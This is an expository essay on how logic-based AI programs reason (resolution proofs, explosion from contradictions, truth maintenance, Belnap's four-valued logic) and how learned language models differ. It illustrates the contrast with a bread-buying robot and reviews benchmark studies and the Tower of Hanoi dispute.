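# Logic-Based AI, the Paradoxes Imagined for It, and How Learned Systems Differ

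## Two ways to build a thinking machine

A logic-based artificial intelligence (AI) program stores facts as sentences of formal logic and draws conclusions from them by explicit rules. Logic-based AI is one branch of symbolic AI, whose programs all work on symbols that stand for things, though many make little use of logic. Symbolic AI led the field from the mid-1950s to about the mid-1980s, and the familiar picture of a thinking machine as literal-minded and helpless before a paradox owes much to it. The AI systems that most people use today are learned systems. Their behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data, and nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Readers need some idea of how both kinds of system work to judge whether a failure that people imagined for the older kind also applies to the newer one.

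### Sentences, rules and proofs

Suppose a household robot buys the family's bread, and its program contains two sentences, "If it is Sunday, the bakery is shut" and "It is Sunday". These imply a third, "The bakery is shut", so the robot stays at home. The first two sentences are the premises of an argument, and the third is its conclusion. An argument is valid when there is no possible situation in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. Validity concerns only the link between the sentences, so if the robot's calendar is wrong and today is Monday, the argument is still valid, even though the robot stays at home needlessly.

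A program cannot survey all possible situations, but it can match patterns. The pattern here is "from P, and if P then Q, derive Q", where P and Q may be any sentences. A fixed pattern like this is called an inference rule. The program needs no information about bread or Sundays to apply it. It finds one stored sentence of the form "if P then Q" and another that matches P, then adds Q to its store. A chain of such steps is called a proof.

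The stored sentences make up the program's knowledge base, which holds whatever the program treats as true, including mistakes. A set of sentences is consistent when all of them could be true together. Suppose a neighbour tells the robot "The bakery is not shut". Any two of the three original sentences could be true together, but all three could not, so the knowledge base is now inconsistent. The inconsistency alone does not show which of the three should be removed.

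### How logic became the model

The idea that a machine might reason in this way came from mathematics. Gottlob Frege, and after him Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, tried to restate mathematics in terms of formal logic. According to *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), this work encouraged a view of logic as a game played with meaningless tokens under purely syntactic rules, which concern only the shape of expressions. A machine can follow such rules because they require no understanding. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an abstract machine that could compute anything a computer can, and in the 1940s engineers built computers that kept their programs in memory as data. List processing, which arrived in 1956, let one item in memory point to another, so that a pattern inside the machine could stand for something else.

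Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, had used these means to build the Logic Theorist. Their 1956 report for the RAND Corporation, *The Logic Theory Machine*, describes a system for discovering proofs in symbolic logic using heuristics, rules of thumb like those people use on hard problems. The program went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Logic was the program's subject matter, much as chess is for a chess program.

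John McCarthy wanted to use logic for everything else as well. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), which he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, he proposed a program called the advice taker. McCarthy and Minsky described it in a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a way of instructing a computer in declarative sentences as well as imperative ones. The advantage is that one could change what the bread robot does on Sundays by telling it a fact, without changing its program. McCarthy's own example was a trip to the airport. The knowledge base holds plain facts, such as where the car is, and the program looks for a list of actions that it can prove will get the traveller there. Nearly thirty years later, McCarthy (1988) still regarded logic as the most straightforward approach to AI and found it implicit in Leibniz and Boole.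 He wrote that the approach began by expressing facts about the world in mathematical logic, especially facts about the effects of actions.

Newell and Simon made the broadest claim for symbols in their 1975 lecture, published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains expressions made of symbols, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The robot's sentence about the bakery designates the bakery because, through that sentence, the robot's errands depend on the bakery. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general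 intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence.

Newell and Simon presented their hypothesis as an empirical one that could be false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease. As evidence, they cited the programs that worked, the success of symbolic models of human problem solving, and the absence of any specific rival, though this last argument would fail once a rival appeared. The hypothesis does not require symbol structures to be logical sentences. They can also be positions in a game or lists of things to do, so one could accept everything Newell and Simon claimed and still think McCarthy's programme a mistake.

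Commercial success came with expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that stored a specialist's knowledge, such as a physician's, largely as if-then rules. They varied in how much logic they used. McCarthy (1987) observed that many of them only drew particular conclusions from general statements and never inferred new general ones, which was enough for many applications. From "all bakeries shut on Sundays", such a program can conclude that a particular bakery is shut this Sunday, but it will not combine two general rules into a third. McCarthy, himself an advocate of logic-based AI, called the success of logic in formalising common sense "moderate", though he also called logic the main tool of the AI systems of the day.

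The philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed the tradition "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence" in a 1985 book, and later explained the term to Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). The tradition assumed that intelligence consists of a large stock of factual knowledge and a flexible ability to think with it. Formal logic had long been associated with thinking and could now be recognised as symbol manipulation, which suggested how a computer might supply that ability. Haugeland chose "old-fashioned" deliberately, because the approach had dominated for about a quarter of a century and, in his view, was already giving way in the mid-1980s as many younger scientists moved to networks that learn.

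### Opponents inside the field

Not all symbolic AI was based on logic, and some of the harshest criticism of logic came from people who also built their programs out of symbols. The field came to call McCarthy's side "logicists". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* connects this usage with the logician Alonzo Church's phrase "the logistic method". Marvin Minsky, who had signed the progress report on the advice taker, became a leading critic of the logicists.

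In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) proposed storing knowledge in larger pieces called frames. A frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. Its upper part holds what is always true of the situation. Below that are slots for the particulars, normally already filled with default values that the program can replace when something else fits the case better. The frame also includes information about how to use it, what to expect next, and what to do if that expectation is wrong. A program with a bakery frame would assume without proof that the shop sells bread, and would drop that assumption if it found the shelves empty.

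Minsky criticized the logicists for keeping facts entirely separate from the rules of inference. A program built this way can deduce whatever its axioms imply, but nobody can tell it *when* a deduction is worth making. He gave the example of crossing a road, where we cannot require the program to prove that no car is coming, because usually no such proof exists.

Minsky also denied that a thinking machine needs, or even should have, a consistent set of beliefs. He argued that people are inconsistent, and that what matters is how they handle a conflict when they meet one. He told of a mathematician who was warned that one more logical step would land his proof in a paradox and replied, "Ah, but I shall not take that step." Minsky thought the preoccupation with consistency had also done harm outside the laboratory, by giving the public a strange idea of what machines in general could and could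 not do. On his account, much of the folklore about logical machines describes a choice some designers made.

Minsky's alternative to logic was less developed than his confident criticism suggests. In the same essay, he apologised for its gaps and admitted that he wrote about attaching and linking the parts of a frame as though it were obvious how to do so, when it was not. Others still shared his impatience with logic. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* reports a decade of experience in which uniform search and "logistic" techniques proved "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems requiring a great deal of knowledge. The logicist programme nevertheless continued, mostly inside the specialised field of knowledge representation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes.

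### Systems that learn

The rival approach, neural networks, is nearly as old. In *One AI or Many?*, Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, told the story as a version of Snow White, with symbolic AI as the artificial sister and neural networks as the heroine. Minsky and Papert himself are the huntsmen sent to kill her with their book *Perceptrons*. Readers took the book as proof that the approach was dead, and for a decade the rewards went to symbolic programs, especially expert systems.

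A neural network is, in effect, a very long arithmetic formula. It multiplies the input numbers by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a few simple fixed functions, and repeats this through many layers to produce the output numbers. The multipliers are the network's parameters. A large language model has billions of them or more, and their values start out random.

A language model is a neural network that works on text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns these into numbers. The network's output is a probability for every token that might come next. Given "On Sundays the bakery is", an untrained network rates "shut" about as likely as any other token in its vocabulary. Training runs the network over real text and compares its probabilities with the token that follows. If the network gave that token probability p, the penalty is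 −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training procedure then shifts every parameter slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. If bakeries in the training text are often closed on Sundays, the parameters move to values that make "shut" probable, even though no programmer entered a sentence about bakeries. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

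A model trained only in this way continues documents, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it again on examples of instructions with good responses, and on ratings of its own responses, until helpful answers become the likely continuation. A reasoning model then learns to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. Typically, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, and adjust the parameters so that chains ending in a right answer become more probable. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including the steps it has already written. The bread robot's program can add a sentence only if it follows from earlier ones by an inference rule. A reasoning model's steps do not have to meet this requirement, although the chain may read like a proof and may even be one.

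This difference also affects how people can study the two kinds of machine. Newell and Simon remarked that nobody needs to build a hundred copies of a theorem prover to find out what is wrong with it, because a few runs and a look at the program are enough. Inspecting a language model's several billion parameters reveals very little by itself, so researchers learn about its behaviour mainly by testing it. They often ask the same question many times, because the model picks tokens partly by chance and its answers vary.

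### Exact hardware

An AI that runs on a computer need not reason logically, or fail where logic fails, even though the hardware is logical. The chips that run a language model consist of circuits that compute "and", "or" and "not" exactly, just like the chips that run a theorem prover. But a weather program also does its arithmetic exactly, and it can still forecast rain for a day that turns out dry. Haugeland told Pagondiotis that the machine itself is neutral, because it will carry out any precisely specified operations on any precisely specified structures, and logic is only one of the things that someone might specify.

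A logic-based program applies its rules to the sentences stored as true, so if those sentences contradict each other, the program reasons from contradictory premises. A language model that receives both "the bakery is shut" and "the bakery is not shut" multiplies and adds as it always does, and the contradiction in the text does not make that arithmetic contradictory. One has to test the model to learn what text it will produce. Running on zeros and ones does not make a system symbolic in Newell and Simon's sense, because they required symbols to designate something, and bits as such do not.

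The same confusion arises over obedience. Haugeland pointed out that a computer cannot refuse to execute whatever program has the highest priority. This is also true of a computer running a language model, but the instructions it must execute are to multiply numbers. The user's request, in English, is part of the data, so the model can refuse it while the chips carry out every instruction.

### The imagined failures

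Most of the disasters that writers and philosophers foresaw for a logical machine concern its sentences and its proofs. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every sentence, so a robot that believed a contradiction could go on to prove anything. A paradox such as "This sentence is false" was supposed to lock a machine in an endless loop or burn it out. Kurt Gödel's theorems limit what a consistent formal system can prove, and some philosophers read them as limits on any machine's mind. A robot might freeze when two of its rules clashed, or never act because it kept deducing what its next action would not change. Without common sense, it might miss exceptions that nobody thought to write down, such as a bakery, normally closed on Sundays, that opens on the Sunday before Christmas. Finally, it might do exactly what an order said and ruin what the person wanted.

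## How each kind of system reaches a conclusion

The bread robot's knowledge base now holds three sentences: "If it is Sunday, the bakery is shut", "If the bakery is shut, the family eats toast" and "It is Sunday". If asked whether the family will eat toast, a theorem-proving program and a language model would almost certainly both answer yes. Unlike the language model, the theorem prover guarantees that its answer follows from these sentences, but that guarantee involves a trade-off.

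### A proof by resolution

Resolution, a method John Alan Robinson published in 1965, lets a program prove a conclusion with a single inference rule. The program assumes the opposite of what it is trying to prove and then looks for a contradiction.

It first rewrites each sentence as a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must be true. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it means the same as "not P, or Q". The three sentences become clauses 1 to 3, and clause 4 is the negation of the conclusion.

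1. It is not Sunday, or the bakery is shut.
2. The bakery is not shut, or the family eats toast.
3. It is Sunday.
4. The family does not eat toast.

The inference rule applies to any two clauses where one contains a statement and the other its denial. It removes the statement and its denial, then joins what remains into a new clause.

5. The bakery is not shut. (From 2 and 4, cancelling the toast.)
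6. It is not Sunday. (From 1 and 5, cancelling the shut bakery.)
7. Nothing remains. (From 3 and 6, cancelling Sunday.)

An empty clause has no alternatives, so it cannot be true. Clauses 1 to 4 therefore cannot all be true. If the robot's three sentences are true, the denial must be false, so the family eats toast.

The rule is safe because whenever the clauses "A or B" and "not A, or C" are both true, "B or C" must also be true. If A is true, the second clause requires C, and if A is false, the first requires B. No chain of such steps, however long, can therefore lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Logicians call this property soundness.

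Robinson's method also works in first-order logic, where statements can cover all things of a kind. "Every bakery is shut today" becomes "x is not a bakery, or x is shut", where x can be anything. To combine this with "Miller's is a bakery", the program sets x to Miller's, cancels the contradictory parts, and gets "Miller's is shut". Robinson also proved that whenever a set of clauses is inconsistent, some sequence of resolution steps reaches the empty clause. So if a conclusion follows from the premises, a proof of it exists for the program to find.

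### What the search costs

Finding that proof may take a very long time, because the rule does not determine which clauses to combine. Four clauses form six pairs, but a hundred form 4,950. If one pair in ten yields a new clause, the program soon has about 600 clauses and 177,000 pairs. After another round it has about 18,000 clauses and 158 million pairs. Nearly all of these steps are correct but do not contribute to the proof. A good method of choosing pairs helps, but it cannot shorten a proof that has to be long. It is obvious that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n holes, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that even the shortest resolution proof of this grows exponentially with n.

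The Logic Theorist had the same difficulty before resolution existed. It worked backwards from a theorem, searching for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which the new one would follow in a step or two. Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in 1957 that about half of its 38 proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica* took less than a minute each. Most of the others took one to five minutes, but a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose steeply with each additional step in the proof. They called the alternative of generating every possible proof in order until the right one turned up the "British Museum algorithm".

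*Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) describes how theorem provers improved. Early provers could handle only toy problems, and resolution was the first breakthrough. Modern provers add strategies that make problems of realistic size manageable without giving up soundness. A program can reason bottom up, from the facts towards the question, or top down, from the question back to facts that would settle it. It can also work down from the question to collect the relevant sentences, then reason up from those alone.

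No search strategy can guarantee an answer to every question. Suppose the robot's premises are that today is a day and that the day after any day is also a day, and someone asks whether the bakery sells cakes. The premises imply nothing about cakes, but a program reasoning bottom up will derive that tomorrow is a day, then that the day after tomorrow is a day, and so on for ever. A program reasoning top down would stop at once because no premise mentions cakes, but other questions would keep it running for ever too. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no procedure can correctly report, for every question in first-order logic, whether the conclusion follows. A thorough search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but it may never end if there is none, and an observer cannot always tell which kind of search is running. The problem is therefore called semi-decidable.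 In practice programmers set a time limit, and a program that reaches it has not established whether the conclusion follows.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that true sentences alone are not enough to reach a conclusion. In his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles starts from the premises that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He wants the Tortoise to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises but says he does not yet see why he must accept the conclusion.

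Achilles asks the Tortoise to also grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants it, and Achilles writes it down as a third premise. But the Tortoise must then accept the conclusion only if he also grants that it must be true when all three premises are true. That becomes a fourth premise, a fifth follows for the same reason, and Achilles is still writing when the narrator returns months later.

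The usual lesson is that an inference rule is something a reasoner does, not another sentence it accepts. Suppose a programmer gives the robot "It is Sunday" and "If it is Sunday, the bakery is shut", but no code for deriving anything. Adding "If both of these are true, the bakery is shut" gives the robot a third sentence but still no way to derive the conclusion. A theorem prover avoids the regress because its rule is part of the running program. When two clauses match, the program adds the resulting clause without needing another premise to justify the step. Expert systems stored their if-then rules as data, but they needed separate code to apply them.

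### The same question in a language model

A language model receives the three sentences and the question as text. It does not convert them into clauses or add a denial, but continues the text one token at a time. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, write the probability of a whole text as a product:

p(y₁, …, y_L) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1})

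Here y₁ to y_L are the tokens, and each factor is the probability of a token given all those before it. If the network assigns 0.98 to "Yes" and 0.02 to "No", a program that picks strictly according to these probabilities will print "No" about one time in fifty and "Yes" otherwise.

The model may instead write out its steps: it is Sunday, so the bakery is shut, so the family eats toast. These steps make the right answer more probable, but no inference rule prevents the model from writing "so the bakery is open" instead of "so the bakery is shut". The model may still be very reliable, because training can produce parameters that handle such patterns correctly nearly every time.

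A user can type an inference rule into a language model's prompt, but this only adds more text, just as Achilles only added more premises in Carroll's regress. Whether the output follows the rule depends on the model's parameters.

McGinness and Baumgartner tested three leading models from each of three dates to measure how reliable models had become over eighteen months. They used PrOntoQA, a program by Saparov and He that generates new deduction problems on demand, so the problems are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Each problem gives facts and rules from which the model must decide whether a statement is true or false. McGinness and Baumgartner chose the hardest settings, in which the rules contradicted real-world knowledge (as "every cat is a reptile" would) and irrelevant sentences surrounded the useful ones. They generated 300 problems, 100 each for one, two and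 three steps of reasoning, and tried several prompts, including one that explained bottom-up reasoning.

| Model | Date | Correct, no method given | Average tokens written | Correct, told to reason bottom up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dec 2023 | 47% | 20 | 69% |
| Gemini (original release) | Dec 2023 | 48% | 3 | 72% |
| GPT-4 | Dec 2023 | 83% | 2 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Sept 2024 | 73% | 88 | 98% |
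| Claude 3 Opus | Sept 2024 | 83% | 316 | 97% |
| GPT-4o | Sept 2024 | 93% | 300 | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | June 2025 | 94% | 1,812 | 97% |
| o3 | June 2025 | 97% | 891 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 99% | 214 | 100% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so two of the 2023 models did no better than chance without guidance. After the 2024 round, McGinness and Baumgartner concluded in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* that progress had stopped. Almost all the improvement since GPT-4 had come from models writing out their steps without being asked. Within a year, the reasoning models of 2025 showed that progress had not stopped.

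The models did not always reach correct answers by the requested reasoning. When prompted to work top down, GPT-4 answered 98.7% of the problems correctly, but only 45.7% of those correct answers had their steps in top-down order. For DeepSeek R1 the corresponding figure was 96.7%. Three steps is a short deduction, though, and the best scores are too close to the maximum to show where these models would begin to fail.

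McGinness and Baumgartner also paired each of three small language models, of 10 to 14 billion parameters, with Z3, a program that tests whether a set of formulas is consistent. The language model only translated each problem into a standard form, and Z3 then determined the answer. Like a resolution prover, Z3 can establish a conclusion by showing that denying it contradicts the premises. These combinations scored between 98% and 100% and used roughly a fifth of the computation that DeepSeek R1 needed. Z3 took between one and ten milliseconds per problem.

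Models can also solve some problems without writing any steps, because each pass through the network does a lot of calculation. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the best models working this way succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes. The length of task that the best models can complete at that rate has doubled roughly every year for six years.

### Believable conclusions

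A resolution prover cancels "shut" against "not shut" whatever the words mean. People find it harder to ignore the meaning. For example, the syllogism (an argument with two premises) "all loaves are baked goods, some baked goods are stale, so some loaves are stale" has a believable conclusion but is invalid, because the stale goods might all be cakes. The syllogism "everything baked is alive, all loaves are baked, so all loaves are alive" is valid, though its conclusion is absurd. People tend to accept arguments of the first kind too readily and reject those of the second, a bias psychologists call a content effect.

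Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models, both on syllogisms and on the Wason selection task, which involves picking the cards that could disprove a rule. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes later studies that extended the finding. Models choosing between conclusions favoured plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises. The bias also appeared in arguments built from "if", "or" and "not", like the robot's argument about toast.

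Models have learned something about logical form. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who traced the parts of a network that handle syllogisms. They found a mechanism that works regardless of content, but the network's knowledge of the world interferes with it. A model can therefore have a usable pattern for valid arguments and still misjudge a valid argument whose conclusion is absurd.

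Researchers now build this weakness into their scoring. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that scores each system on syllogisms by the formula

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where CE is the size of the content effect. If believability makes no difference, CE is zero and the score equals the accuracy. A CE of 1 already removes about two fifths of the score. The UFAL-CUNI entry deals with the problem by letting a language model translate the sentences and leaving the verdict to a theorem prover, Prover9. Believability cannot influence the prover, though it could still distort the translation.

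The PrOntoQA results suggest that reasoning models can largely overcome the bias on short deductions, since the 2025 models answered nearly every question correctly from premises that contradicted the facts. But McGinness and Baumgartner did not test the same problems with believable premises, so their figures cannot show how much of the bias remains.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A widely publicized argument about whether language models reason concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the smaller disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number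 of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, on this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They made the puzzles larger while keeping the rules the same, collected 25 attempts at each size, and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and almost always failed with eight. Near the size where they began to fail, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left.

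When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure into the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, cited this failure in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* and pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with a program in 1957. He acknowledged that many people also fail with eight disks, which weakens the argument, but replied that we build computers to be reliable where people are not. That is a fair demand of a machine, but it leaves open whether failing at eight disks means that a system cannot reason.

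Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, argued that the experiments were at fault. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, and the models had scored zero for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models got it right nearly every time, though he admitted that he had run too few trials for firm statistics. The models could also have reproduced the program from their training data, since it is well known.

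Shojaee and colleagues conceded part of this in a revised version and dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They noted that most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. The complaint about length was weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, the token limit left room for 12 or 13 disks, but accuracy collapsed before nine. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, earlier than it would have if the model had merely abbreviated its answer.

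A more interesting reply accepts the failures and explains them differently. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that a network picks out the relevant earlier tokens slightly inaccurately, and that these small errors add up over a long task until one of them tips the output to a wrong token. They derive a formula for accuracy in terms of the length of the task, c, and two numbers fitted to the data. One of these, r, is a rate of noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

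accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

When r is one in ten thousand, accuracy is nearly 100% at length 10, 63% at length 100 and about 10% at length 300. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly without a sudden change in how the model works.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks and three models. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disk labels to prevent recall and supplied a simple rule for each move. Accuracy fell with task length much as the formula predicts. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, but it fitted once the prompt forced a single method. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models, but the data are public.

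Accumulated noise explains errors in the long puzzles better than errors in the short ones. It is probably not why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong at about the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few such puzzles in training because they are rare on the web. Noise alone also does not explain why the same model made its first error before move 50 in Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, but only after move 100 with 10.

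Later models still fail, but on larger puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, and again found high accuracy on small puzzles and a sharp drop on larger ones. They took the abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching, assuming that the accuracy of real step-by-step reasoning would decline gradually. Their own arithmetic undermines that assumption, because if each move is right with probability p, the chance of getting L moves right is pᴸ. For p = 0.99, that is 73% for a Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) and 8% for one with eight (255 moves), so a system that reasoned step by step but got one move in a hundred wrong would also show a sharp drop.

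Catching slips helps, as we would expect if they cause the failures. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks in 1,048,575 moves without an error. The system asks a language model for one move at a time and chooses each move by a vote among repeated answers. People had divided up the task and supplied the strategy.

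## Contradictory premises

The neighbour's remark that the bakery was not shut made the bread robot's knowledge base inconsistent. In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every sentence, including those unrelated to the bakery. Logicians call this "explosion", and it is the basis of many stories about machines broken by a contradiction.

### How one contradiction proves everything

Let P be "The bakery is shut" and let Q be any sentence at all, such as "The robot can fly". The proof takes three lines:

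1. The bakery is shut, so the bakery is shut or the robot can fly. (P, so P or Q.)
2. The bakery is not shut. (Not P.)
3. So the robot can fly. (Q.)

Line 1 is safe because an "or" sentence is true if either half is true. Line 3 rules out one half, which leaves the other. If Q is "The robot cannot fly", the same three lines prove that too. The same result follows directly from the definition of validity, because contradictory premises can never all be true while the conclusion is false.

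A resolution prover gets there in one step. Asked whether the robot can fly, it adds the denial as clause 3:

1. The bakery is shut.
2. The bakery is not shut.
3. The robot cannot fly.
4. Nothing remains. (From 1 and 2.)

The program reports a proof, although it never used clause 3, so it could answer yes to any other question in the same way. It would not print every sentence unprompted, because resolution has no step that adds an arbitrary "or Q" to a clause.

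This behaviour makes a contradiction easy to diagnose. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a language model trained to submit logic problems to Z3, a consistency checker. In one problem, Z3 found that the premises were inconsistent with both a hypothesis and its negation. The model then submitted the premises alone, and Z3 found them inconsistent.

### Why real programs seldom exploded

Explosion concerns what follows from the premises, but a program derives only what its rules and search reach. A basic program in Prolog, a logic programming language from the early 1970s, cannot even express the contradiction. It consists of facts, such as "It is Sunday", and rules of the form "Q if P". Every fact and every conclusion is positive, so the programmer cannot enter "The bakery is not shut" as a fact. Such a program is always consistent, because all its sentences would hold in a world where every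 statement it mentions was true.

In Prolog, "not" means that an attempted proof failed. If the program cannot prove that the bakery is shut, it treats "not shut" as true. The programmer could enter "The bakery is open" as a positive fact, but Prolog would treat "open" and "shut" as unrelated words. If asked whether the robot can fly, the program would look for a fact or rule about flying, find none, and answer no. Programs that reason forwards from such rules don't derive unrelated conclusions from a contradiction either. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) uses one to define what follows from its test problems, and notes that classical derivation would explode on the contradictory ones.

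Some resolution provers avoid the clash because of how they search. The set-of-support strategy, which Larry Wos and colleagues introduced in 1965, normally starts from the denial of the conclusion and allows only steps that use the denial or something derived from it. In the example above, clauses 1 and 2 come from the knowledge base, so the program never combines them. It finds nothing that cancels the denial, "The robot cannot fly," and stops. The strategy is guaranteed to find every proof only if the knowledge base is consistent. That limit helps here because the proof it misses depends on the contradiction.

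None of this resolves the contradiction. A Prolog robot that stores both "The bakery is open" and "The bakery is shut" may act on both, walking to the shop and also putting yesterday's bread in the toaster. Its mistakes are limited to actions that depend on whether the bakery is open, but nothing alerts the owner to them.

### Recording reasons

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) gave programs a way to recover from a contradiction. A truth maintenance system works alongside a reasoning program and records the program's reasons for believing each sentence. A reason can require the program to believe some sentences and not others. A sentence is "in" if the requirements of at least one of its reasons are met, and "out" otherwise. "Out" means only that the program has no such reason to believe the sentence, not that the sentence is false. An assumption is a sentence that is in because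 some other sentence is out.

Suppose the robot holds these sentences:

| Sentence | Reason for holding it |
|---|---|
| It is Sunday | Given |
| The bakery is keeping its usual hours | "The bakery has special hours today" is out |
| The bakery is shut | It is Sunday, and the bakery is keeping its usual hours |
| The family eats toast | The bakery is shut |

The neighbour now adds "The bakery is not shut". The system traces "The bakery is shut" back through its reasons and finds one assumption, that the bakery is keeping its usual hours. It uses the contradiction as a reason for "The bakery has special hours today", which comes in. The assumption then goes out, along with "The bakery is shut" and the sentence about toast. If the neighbour later admits looking at the wrong shop, the new reason no longer holds, and all three sentences return without the robot having to work them out again.

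The method works only if a programmer has marked some sentences as open to doubt. If the programmer had entered the robot's Sunday rule as a plain fact, the system would have had no assumption to withdraw and could only have reported the conflict. When several assumptions contribute to a contradiction, logic does not determine which one to give up, so the program needs some other basis for choosing.

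### A database told both yes and no

In *How a Computer Should Think* (1977), the philosopher Nuel Belnap instead let the contradiction stay. He imagined a computer that receives information from several usually reliable sources and has to answer questions before anyone can sort out their disagreements. For each basic statement, the computer records separately whether any source has affirmed it and whether any source has denied it. This gives four values: True (only affirmed), False (only denied), Both and None.

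The values of longer sentences follow from these records. "Not" swaps affirmed and denied. An "or" sentence counts as affirmed if at least one part is affirmed, and as denied only if both parts are denied. Suppose one source has told the database that the bakery is shut and another that it is not, while the robot, according to its manual, cannot fly.

| Sentence | Affirmed | Denied | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
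| The bakery is shut | Yes | Yes | Both |
| The bakery is not shut | Yes | Yes | Both |
| The robot can fly | No | Yes | False |
| The bakery is shut, or the robot can fly | Yes | Yes | Both |

In Belnap's logic, an inference is acceptable if its conclusion is affirmed whenever all its premises are. The first line of the explosion proof passes this test, but the last fails because "The bakery is shut, or the robot can fly" and "The bakery is not shut" are both affirmed while "The robot can fly" is not. The database can therefore report that its sources disagree about the bakery and still answer correctly that the robot cannot fly.

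This is a serious loss, because resolution depends on the step that fails. Cancelling "shut" against "not shut" is safe only if a statement and its denial are never both true, which isn't guaranteed in Belnap's computer. The computer can't use the step even where its sources agree, unless a programmer adds a way to mark undisputed statements.

Logics without explosion are called paraconsistent. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, 2025) describes a "Belnap computer" that combines such a logic with a language model. It queries the model about basic statements, asking separately whether the model can verify each statement and whether it can refute it. If both answers are yes, the reasoning program records the conflict and continues reasoning.

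### Separate contexts

Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, became too large for anyone to keep all of it consistent. Its designers divided the knowledge base into contexts, which they called microtheories. Sentences within a context are supposed to agree, but they may contradict sentences in another context. For example, "Vampires exist" can be true in the context of a novel and false in the context of biology. Answering a question about blood donors need not involve both contexts.

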